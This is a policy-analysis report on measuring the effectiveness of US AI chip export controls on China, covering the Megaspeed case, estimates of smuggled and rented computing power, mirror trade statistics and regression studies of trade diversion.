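| Enforcement staff doubles | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Staff doubles and a quarter of the smuggling stops | 750 | 4% | 30 |
| Smuggling halves and detection quadruples | 500 | 8% | 40 |

Cases can double from 20 to 40 whether smuggling doubles, stays the same or halves. To choose between these explanations, an analyst needs separate evidence on the chance of detection. Staff numbers and budgets help somewhat, though twice as many investigators will not necessarily find twice as many smugglers. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, describes a bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts at the bureau. If cuts halved the chance of detection in the first row, cases would fall to 10 even if smuggling were unchanged, and the fall could be mistaken for better compliance.

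Enforcement policy can also change the number of violations. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes a bureau that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Higher fines should deter deliberate smuggling, but less training could lead exporters to make more honest mistakes, which are easier to find. Recorded cases could then rise while serious diversion fell.

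Random inspections would give a better measure. Suppose 2,000 foreign data centres hold controlled chips and officials inspect 200 of them, chosen at random. If chips are missing at 10, the best estimate is that they are missing at 5 per cent of all sites, or about 100, with a margin of roughly 3 percentage points either way. If officials instead inspect the 200 most suspicious sites and find chips missing at 60, they catch six times as many offenders but learn almost nothing about the other 1,800 sites. An agency that has to show Congress results will prefer to inspect the suspicious sites, which is the better way to catch smugglers.

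Two separate lists of offenders can also help estimate the total number of diverting firms. Suppose investigators have identified 40 such firms and journalists 30, with 6 on both lists. The investigators found a fifth of the journalists' firms, so if they also found a fifth of all diverting firms, there are about 200. But journalists and investigators often follow the same tips and notice the same large buyers, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. With 15 firms on both lists, the estimate would be 80, even if the true number were still 200.

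### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power for training AI models, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. It has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 graphics processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. These purchases do not show that any chip reached a forbidden user.

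Events marked "official" below come from the two departments' statement or the listing rule. The others come from unnamed people who spoke to the *New York Times*, as summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation | Official |
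| May 2025 | Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang | Official |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation | Official, no exact date |
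| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case and said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had given permission | Alleged |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce paused its own work | Alleged |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS filed the rule that put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List | Official |

The cause of the reported pause is disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the *Times* account under a headline that links the pause to the lawyer's intervention. But according to the same reporting, BIS staff declined to meet the lawyer, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", and the Justice Department requested the pause. Civil investigators often pause their work during a criminal inquiry, so the sequence alone does not prove interference. The two departments confirmed that the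 case had moved but did not mention a pause. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, also cites reports that the listing stalled for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it.

The listing came 22 to 34 months after Commerce opened its investigation, depending on when in 2024 the investigation began, and 17 months after the inspection. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of imports after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off, about a sixth of the hardware Megaspeed has reportedly acquired since 2023. If Bloomberg and Nvidia are both right, other sellers supplied the chips, and an earlier listing would have applied to them as well as to Nvidia.

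BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December. Publicity probably influenced the timing of the listing, since BIS acted after weeks of press reports about an undisclosed relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

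Jensen Huang answered questions about the case before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that Nvidia had complied with the controls, but added, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He also told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the customer seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed equipment at a data centre (IANS, *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, 2026). A Justice Department official has said that the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Nvidia says it did not know of any diversion. A Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company and when (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

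In a dataset of official records, Megaspeed would appear as one end-use check in 2025, some of the seven Entity List additions in 2026 and no prosecutions. A researcher who dated enforcement from the listing would be 17 months late, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Any fall in Megaspeed's purchases between then and the listing would be counted in the "before" period, making the listing look less effective than it was. But June 2025 is also an imperfect starting date if the later imports came from other sellers.

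### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the government to assess the controls and publish the result. Greg Stanton, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 April. It would give the State Department's intelligence bureau, working with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence, 360 days to report on every American control on chips and chipmaking tools bound for China.

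The bureau would have to state each control's original purpose and measure its effects, with numbers as far as practicable. It would measure the effects on China's military and surveillance capabilities, its ability to make or obtain advanced chips, its chip industry's revenue and world market share, and its AI computing capacity and model use. It would also have to measure how much American companies lost and whether that revenue went to firms in allied countries or in China, which helps show whether a control builds up a Chinese rival. The bureau would then judge whether each control had achieved its purpose and whether supplies from elsewhere had undermined it.

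The data may not be enough to assess each control separately, since several rules often apply to the same firm within a few years. The bill does not call for an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. It calls for ways to strengthen enforcement, but does not list licence decisions, inspections or detected violations among the required data. Its sponsors also state at the outset that the controls have affected China's military modernisation, chip industry and AI development, although whether they have is part of what the report is supposed to establish.

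congress.wiki, a site that summarises bills, lists three objections to the report. Smugglers could exploit published gaps in enforcement, detailed commercial data could hurt American companies, and the deadline could strain the agencies. The bill allows a classified annex, which should take care of most of the sensitive enforcement detail. Commercial secrecy is harder to protect, even with totals instead of company figures. If only Nvidia and AMD sell a class of chip to China, either can subtract its own sales from the published total and learn the other's. Grouping several products or delaying publication would reduce the problem, but would also make the figures less useful for studying a single rule.

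AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* lists no action on the bill after the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. In June, Stanton offered the same reporting requirement as an amendment to a larger bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). If Congress does not pass the original bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the bill became law on the last day of that term, the report would be due at the end of December 2027.

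## Counting diverted chips and rented computing power

Official records leave out undetected smuggled chips, and cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. Researchers therefore estimate both amounts from known smuggling cases, sellers' listings, customs data and the likely needs of Chinese AI companies. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the evidence is thin and they count different things.

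### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would treat an old processor and a new one as equal. Researchers instead convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{\text{peak speed of chip } i}{\text{peak speed of an H100}}$$

Here n<sub>i</sub> is the number of chips of type i, and the speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a short format common in AI. BIS's total processing performance is almost the same measure on a different scale. The figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, imply that one B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.77, Nvidia's A100 as 0.32 and the H20 as 0.15.

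H100-equivalents measure how many operations a chip can perform and ignore memory, networking and software. Memory matters because a chip has to fetch data before it can calculate. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the number of operations only half the story. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which convert to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users. On that view, the same purchases would count as at least 1.5 million H100s for inference.

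An analyst who judged the rules in H100-equivalents would find that Chinese buyers lost nothing by switching from the H100 to the H800 after October 2022, because the H800 counts as one full H100-equivalent despite its slower links to other chips. The same measure would show a loss of 85 per cent per chip from the switch to the H20 a year later, even though buyers who mainly wanted to run models may have lost nothing.

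The gap between chips' speed and their usefulness is also changing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, but most estimates of China's computing power still use the older unit.

### From known cases to a total

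Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, Nvidia found servers at Megaspeed equivalent to about 86,000 graphics processors, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

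Most of these are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers as arriving there, though it also alleges that most of the servers the middleman company ordered went to China. Some chips may also have gone on to other countries. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by the business-data company WireScreen, identifies several Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

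To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI reduces the count for doubtful claims and then scales it up for smuggling that nobody detected:

$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{share that reached China} \times \text{accuracy of reports}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

The researchers assume that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers also assume that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the figure to roughly 150,000. The total is 600,000 if investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they detect a tenth, and under 190,000 if they detect four-fifths.

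The actual calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and computes the result. It gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the rough sum above. The range is wide almost entirely because the detection rate is uncertain.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The researchers based their central value of about 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). They give the upper end of the plausible range as 80 per cent in the text but 60 per cent in a note. They argue that the rate is fairly high because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, which seldom happens with drugs. But two cases account for most of the known total, so a rate of 25 per cent implies that several more schemes of that size,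 or a very large number of small ones, have gone unnoticed.

The known total of diverted chips for any year also keeps rising after the year ends. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company in the Supermicro case long before the indictment made the allegations public. Recent years can therefore appear to have less diversion than earlier ones only because their cases have not yet become public.

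### Estimates from the resale market

Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so many sellers advertise openly. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used this openness in a June 2025 estimate of the market's size in 2024. They multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. They put the number of sellers at 38 to 150, in line with 2024 newspaper investigations that found more than 70 distributors and nearly 100 shops. Annual sales per seller were far less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, both near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, the market would be 120,000 chips a year. CNAS's central estimate was about 140,000, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

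Reporters spoke to only a minority of the sellers they found. Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, which would inflate the estimate. Companies that arranged their own imports would not appear in the listings.

Epoch AI extended this method to 2025. It allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government blocked the H20 and the *Financial Times* found one seller that had sold nearly $400 million of chips. It also assumed that reporters could find the resellers handling about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

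The researchers then averaged random draws from the two methods, with more weight on the case-based one. This produced their headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower bound is higher than that of either method alone. Averaging narrows a range in this way when the two estimates have unrelated errors, but these two both rely heavily on press investigations and share five cases. The claim that the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 therefore looks too confident, since the case-based method alone allows for a much lower total.

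The published estimates, converted to a common basis by Epoch AI, are closer in chips than in computing power:

| Estimate (median) | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. CNAS assumed that about a third of the 2024 chips were older A100s, and Epoch's researchers assumed about a sixth. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 but counted every chip as an H100, so the same chips come to 140,000 H100-equivalents instead of 103,000. Its 2025 estimate is also sensitive to single cases, with the median rising from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

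In the last row of the table, the number of smuggled chips rises by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power triples. Newer chips therefore account for most of the growth in computing power. Nvidia's legal customers were moving to the same new chips over that period.

These estimates also cannot be used to measure how smugglers responded to a particular rule. For 2024, Epoch AI divided its annual figure among the quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced in the previous quarter. For 2025, it assumed that some sellers could become much larger while the H20 ban was in force. If a researcher used the quarterly series to test whether the ban increased smuggling, the result would partly reflect that assumption.

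A count without scaling gives a firmer but much lower figure. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, tallied only chips named in six months of Chinese government records and in trade data, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

### Mirror statistics

A shipment between two countries should appear in the customs records of both, and mirror statistics compare the two. They are useful for counting diverted chips because a smuggler has good reason to mislead officials in Malaysia, where exporting an American AI chip requires a permit, but had little reason to mislead Chinese customs before Beijing began to limit imports of Nvidia chips.

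In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz compared the two countries' figures for server trade between them. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

The $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro case held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. As a rough conversion at the same prices, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's median for all smuggling in those two years. This estimate cannot be added to the case-based total because both may include the same hardware, as the data centres with Megaspeed's missing chips are also in Malaysia.

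Several innocent causes could account for part of the gap. The most important is that importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. The server adds to the gap even if it is unrestricted. An analyst can test for this by checking Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore. If $2 billion of servers had gone to those places and then on to China, only $1.2 billion of the gap would be left to explain.

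The same difference in recording can also hide smuggling. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia on its way to China, Chinese customs should record it as Taiwanese, so it will not appear in the Malaysian gap.

Goods in transit are another problem, because countries generally leave them out of their export statistics. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes 30 servers that officials seized in October in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another and were labeled as electric components. If they had reached China under an accurate label, China would have recorded them as servers, while Malaysia would have recorded them as something else or not at all. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement in 2025, which gave smugglers a new reason to mislabel goods, so the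 gap between the two countries' records could have widened that year without any increase in smuggling.

The customs category also covers much more than restricted AI servers. It includes ordinary servers and probably servers with H20 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025. Import values usually include shipping and insurance while export values do not, but this matters less, because even a 10 per cent difference on $0.6 billion would explain only $60 million.

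Prices help to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the value of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia by their number and gets an average of $350,000 to $450,000. The 30 servers that Malaysia seized were worth about $407,000 each. Ordinary servers cost far less, and the eight H20s in a typical AI server would together cost only about $100,000. An average around $400,000 is therefore good evidence that most of the money was spent on powerful AI hardware.

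But the average reached that level only in 2026, while the Malaysian gap is for 2024 and 2025, so the high prices can't establish what the earlier shipments contained. By August 2026, some powerful chips (licensed H200s) were also entering China legally.

Nanos and colleagues also report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. As they explain, most of that gap probably arises because China records imports by country of origin, while Taiwan records exports by destination. A server made in Taiwan and sold through a third country counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China, whether or not the sale was legal. The ratio therefore shows that the trade is indirect, but not that it is illicit. Using public trade data as a whole, they estimate that suspicious trade came to about $11 billion or more in 2026.

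The firm's largest claim is that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It bases this on its own data, much of it unpublished, as well as the Taiwanese gap. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 to 1 million chips. Epoch's median estimate is 466,000 chips through 2025. Another year of smuggling could explain part of the difference.

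SemiAnalysis has also long found that more Nvidia chips leave the factories than appear in known data centres outside China. This gap is very sensitive to error. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI total, so a 3 per cent error in counting data centres outside China could create or hide a gap that large.

### China's total computing stock

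The supply-side part of the ChinaTalk study, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up every source of chips available to Chinese companies:

| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
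| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most reliable part of the total, because the sellers are public companies whose accounts give a good idea of sales to China. Counts of Chinese-made chips also come largely from company reports, but it is uncertain whether those chips reach their stated speed in use. More than half of the total is smuggled or rented chips, which no seller reports. The figures do not subtract worn-out chips, and nobody knows how well large clusters of smuggled chips run without support from Nvidia.

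The demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, is based on the work that the chips have to do. Corvino estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100-equivalents running all the time. Because inference chips are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, these uses require about 431,000. Training needs 298 million chip-hours a year, a figure based on DeepSeek's published training run and guesses about other developers. If training chips run for four months a year at 80 per cent of capacity, training requires another 128,000.

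The sum of about 558,000 is the smallest stock that could do all this work. Corvino then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

$$\frac{237{,}000 / 0.55 + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

The two ChinaTalk writers compared their results only after they had finished, and they take the match as a sign that the figure may be about right. The match is weak confirmation, because the demand-side estimate assumes that 20 per cent of the chips are working, a share based on conversations and common opinion. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

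The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. If 20 per cent is the share of chips working at a given moment, the figure divided by 0.20 should be the computing power in use at that moment. Training averages about 34,000 H100-equivalents over the year, so the amount in use is about 271,000. Dividing that by 0.20 gives 1.4 million, about half the published figure.

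The two totals also differ in which chips they cover. Corvino's final step concerns chips that China has bought, while Zakaria's total includes about a million that Chinese companies rent. Without the rented chips, the supply-side estimate is 1.8 million.

Chinese official figures are lower but harder to interpret. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a Chinese industry conference that put national capacity at 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and an H100 performs about one thousandth of that at 16 bits, so the figure equals roughly 800,000 H100s. It dates from six months before the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether the organisers knew of smuggled chips or included them.

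### Computing power rented abroad

Renting was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, so companies had less reason to hide it, but they had no duty to report it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount rented between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper bound starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. King removes sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Removing the computing power that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and accounting for the remaining smaller buyers brings the figure to 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented this much only if no other customer had rented anything, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they did rent.

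The lower bound adds up reported arrangements, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Zakaria's median of about 1 million also starts from known projects, most importantly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He then multiplies the result to allow for unreported rentals, but that multiplier is as hard to check as the detection rate for smuggling.

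Counting reported deals can also overstate the computing power a company can currently use. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned cluster worth about $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, its 36,000 chips would add 90,000 H100-equivalents. But the operator, Aolani Cloud, said at the time that it was running only about $100 million of hardware, so an estimate that included the whole deal at once would have counted far more computing power than ByteDance could use.

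Researchers also disagree about how useful rented chips are. ChinaTalk suggests that delays in sending data over long distances probably keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Delays should matter little once the training data are in the foreign data centre, because the chips then communicate mainly with each other.

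### Which chips each figure includes

Some of the disagreement disappears once the definitions are clear:

| Figure | H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total implied by Epoch AI | About 1.9 million | Included | Left out |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | 2.8 million | Included | Included |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | 2.8 million | Not separated | Not separated |
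| Chinese conference, June 2025 | About 0.8 million | Unclear | Apparently left out |
| King | 0.67–9 million | Left out | The only chips counted |

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips are about a third of China's computing power, while in Zakaria's table they are 16 per cent. Zakaria's total includes rented chips. Without them, the smuggled share rises to 25 per cent, so about half of the disagreement comes from whether rented chips are counted. The rest comes from different estimates of smuggling and of Chinese production.

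The estimated effect of renting also depends on how much computing power China is assumed to have already. King writes that a million rented H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by at least 80 per cent, which implies a base of no more than about 1.3 million. The increase would be 56 per cent if the base were Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million chips inside China, which includes smuggled ones.

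Countries' shares of world computing power can also mislead, because the company using a chip may not own it or be based in the country where it sits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A chip in Virginia counts as American in those figures even if ByteDance rents it. Counting chips by owner has the same problem, because most of the largest owners are cloud companies that rent out part of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Neither measure would change if the US government stopped Chinese companies from renting and other customers took over the same chips.

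The November 2026 rule may produce better data on rentals because it requires a licence for those above a certain size. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan, which the Carnegie Endowment describes, amounts to about 37,500 H100-equivalents, roughly fifty times the threshold. Licence applications for deals of this size would give BIS its first official record of large rentals abroad, although the law would normally keep the applications confidential. The record would not show how much Chinese companies rented before the rule.

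## Trade statistics and the shift to other suppliers

Customs records also cover legal trade, which is much larger than smuggling. After the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking tools, Chinese companies could go without them or buy from other countries. The European Commission study by Bonnet and colleagues finds that American chip exports to China fell, while other countries sold China far more chipmaking equipment. The rise in equipment sales is well documented, but it is less certain that the American rules caused it.

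### How the comparison works

The study covers monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 by the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. It follows 32 customs codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and components, and two for wafers and related chemicals. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China. The researchers leave out Entity List additions and examine four rules that applied to buyers throughout China:

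| Rule took effect | Chip codes affected | Equipment codes affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| August 2022 | 5 | 0 |
| October 2022 | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023 | 11 | 5 |

Their regression predicts the value of each trade flow:

$$E[X_{odpt}] = \exp(\beta D_{dpt} + a_{odp} + b_{opt} + c_{odt})$$

X is exports of product p from origin o to destination d in month t. D equals one for a restricted product sent to China after the rule and zero otherwise, so β measures the effect of the rule.

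The other three terms are fixed effects, which are baselines that the regression estimates from the data. If Japan has always sold many etching machines to China, for example, the term a accounts for that. If Japan sells more of them everywhere in a given month because a new factory has opened, b accounts for the increase. If Japan sells more of everything to China that month because the yen is weak, c accounts for it. The regression attributes to the rule only the change in exports of restricted products to China that these baselines do not explain.

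The researchers estimate the equation by a Poisson method, which fits the value of trade directly. The older approach fits the logarithm of that value, so it drops every month without a shipment, because zero has no logarithm. The older approach also gives a doubling the same weight whether the flow is small or large, whereas the Poisson method gives large flows more influence. A coefficient β corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (e<sup>β</sup> − 1), so the study's β of 0.508 for equipment from outside the United States is a rise of 66.2 per cent.

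### What changed

| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change (+19%) | −22% |
| All the others together | +66% | No change |
| European Union | +139% | No significant change (−8%) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| South Korea | No significant change (+24%) | No significant change (+17%) |
| Malaysia | No significant change (+11%) | No significant change (+1%) |
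| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The 66.2 per cent rise is worth about $11.45 billion a year compared with the average before the rules. The estimate ranges from roughly 38 to 100 per cent, so there was almost certainly some increase. The 21.6 per cent fall in American chip exports is much less certain, with a range from a 39 per cent fall to no change.

With the logarithmic method, the equipment increase is only 23 per cent. This lower estimate suggests that a few very large flows grew most, as one would expect if Chinese chipmakers were buying expensive European lithography machines.

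Bonnet and colleagues also estimate the effect month by month, using a method that avoids forbidden comparisons. Equipment exports from the other countries were about 19 per cent below their expected level two months after a rule and close to it until the seventh month. They were 95 per cent above it in the eighth month and 156 per cent in the tenth. The monthly estimates stop there, so they show only three months of high exports, though the researchers call the increase persistent. With this method, the average increase over the whole period after a rule is 22 per cent, a third of the headline figure.

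The estimates for the months before the rule also raise some doubt. The study's text says that none is statistically significant, but its table shows exports 34 per cent higher than expected eight months before the rule, with a margin of error that excludes zero. One such month out of nine could easily be chance. Still, exports of machines that cost millions of dollars each vary a great deal from month to month, and three high months are a small sample.

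### The export-tax equivalent

To compare the controls with tariffs, the researchers calculate the export tax that would have changed trade by the same percentage:

$$\tau = -\frac{\Delta X / X}{\varepsilon}$$

ΔX/X is the proportional change in exports and ε is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent. The researchers' main value for ε is 5, which comes from earlier research on trade in manufactured goods. With this value, the 21.6 per cent fall in American chip exports is equivalent to a 4.3 per cent tax.

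| Result | Change in exports | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips, Poisson | −21.6% | 7.2% tax | 4.3% tax | 3.1% tax |
| American chips, logarithmic | −36.1% | 12.0% tax | 7.2% tax | 5.2% tax |
| Other countries' equipment, Poisson | +66.2% | 22.1% subsidy | 13.2% subsidy | 9.5% subsidy |
| Other countries' equipment, logarithmic | +22.7% | 7.6% subsidy | 4.5% subsidy | 3.2% subsidy |

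No buyer faced a 4 per cent tax, so the figure can make the controls seem milder than they were. Suppose a customs code covers $100 million of exports, of which $22 million are advanced chips. If a rule stops all the advanced chips and leaves the rest alone, exports fall by 22 per cent and the formula gives a tax of 4.4 per cent. But buyers of ordinary chips pay nothing extra, and buyers of advanced chips cannot get them at all.

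The formula is also an approximation that is most accurate for small changes. With a constant elasticity of 5, a 66 per cent rise in exports corresponds to a price cut of about 10 per cent, whereas the formula gives 13 per cent.

### Replacement or a buying boom

American equipment exports did not fall significantly in the study, so it is unclear what the extra European and Japanese machines replaced. American exports of chipmaking tools to China fell by $2.6 billion between 2021 and 2024. Even if other suppliers replaced all of those exports, that would account for less than a quarter of their extra $11.45 billion in sales. Some of the rest may be sales that American firms would have won in a growing market, and some is probably demand that would have existed anyway.

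The fixed effects do not account for a rise in Chinese demand specific to the restricted tools. The researchers partly address this by controlling for Chinese demand in broader product groups, which cuts the estimated increase from 66 to 37 per cent. The lower estimate is still statistically significant, but it is too high if Chinese government subsidies favoured the restricted tools over others in the same group.

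Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used a different comparison and got partly opposite results. The data cover exports by 36 countries from January 2018 to September 2023. The regression controls for monthly changes in China's total demand for each product, so it measures whether one country's sales to China grew more slowly than its competitors' sales of the same product. On that measure, American and Dutch equipment exports fell significantly after October 2022 and Japanese exports did not change.

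The American results are compatible. If American equipment exports grew by 19 per cent and other countries' by 66, American firms sold 28 per cent less than they would have if their exports had grown as fast as the others'. Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), in *The Threat of Economic Deglobalization from Cold War 2.0*, also found a significant fall in American equipment exports after October 2022. The Dutch results are harder to reconcile. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because Dutch exports to China rose sharply only from May 2023, and Hayakawa's data end that September.

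*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2024), by the South Korean research institute KIEP, reports a 32.5 per cent decline in China's equipment imports. The decline was concentrated in regions with advanced plants and foreign chipmakers such as Samsung and SK Hynix. National imports could have risen at the same time if Chinese-owned factories elsewhere were buying tools to make older kinds of chips. The national total would then understate how much the controls restricted advanced production.

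Customs data also record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the company that made it. Applied Materials, for example, builds tools in Singapore as well as in the United States, so some of Singapore's 94 per cent increase may be sales by American firms.

### Broad product codes and Taiwanese chips

A single six-digit customs code covers processors and controllers, from chips that train AI models to chips that run washing machines. Trade data under this code usually understate the effect of a control because they include unrestricted goods. They understate it more when buyers switch to unrestricted products under the same code. Total trade under the code may then rise even if the control has stopped all trade in the items it covers.

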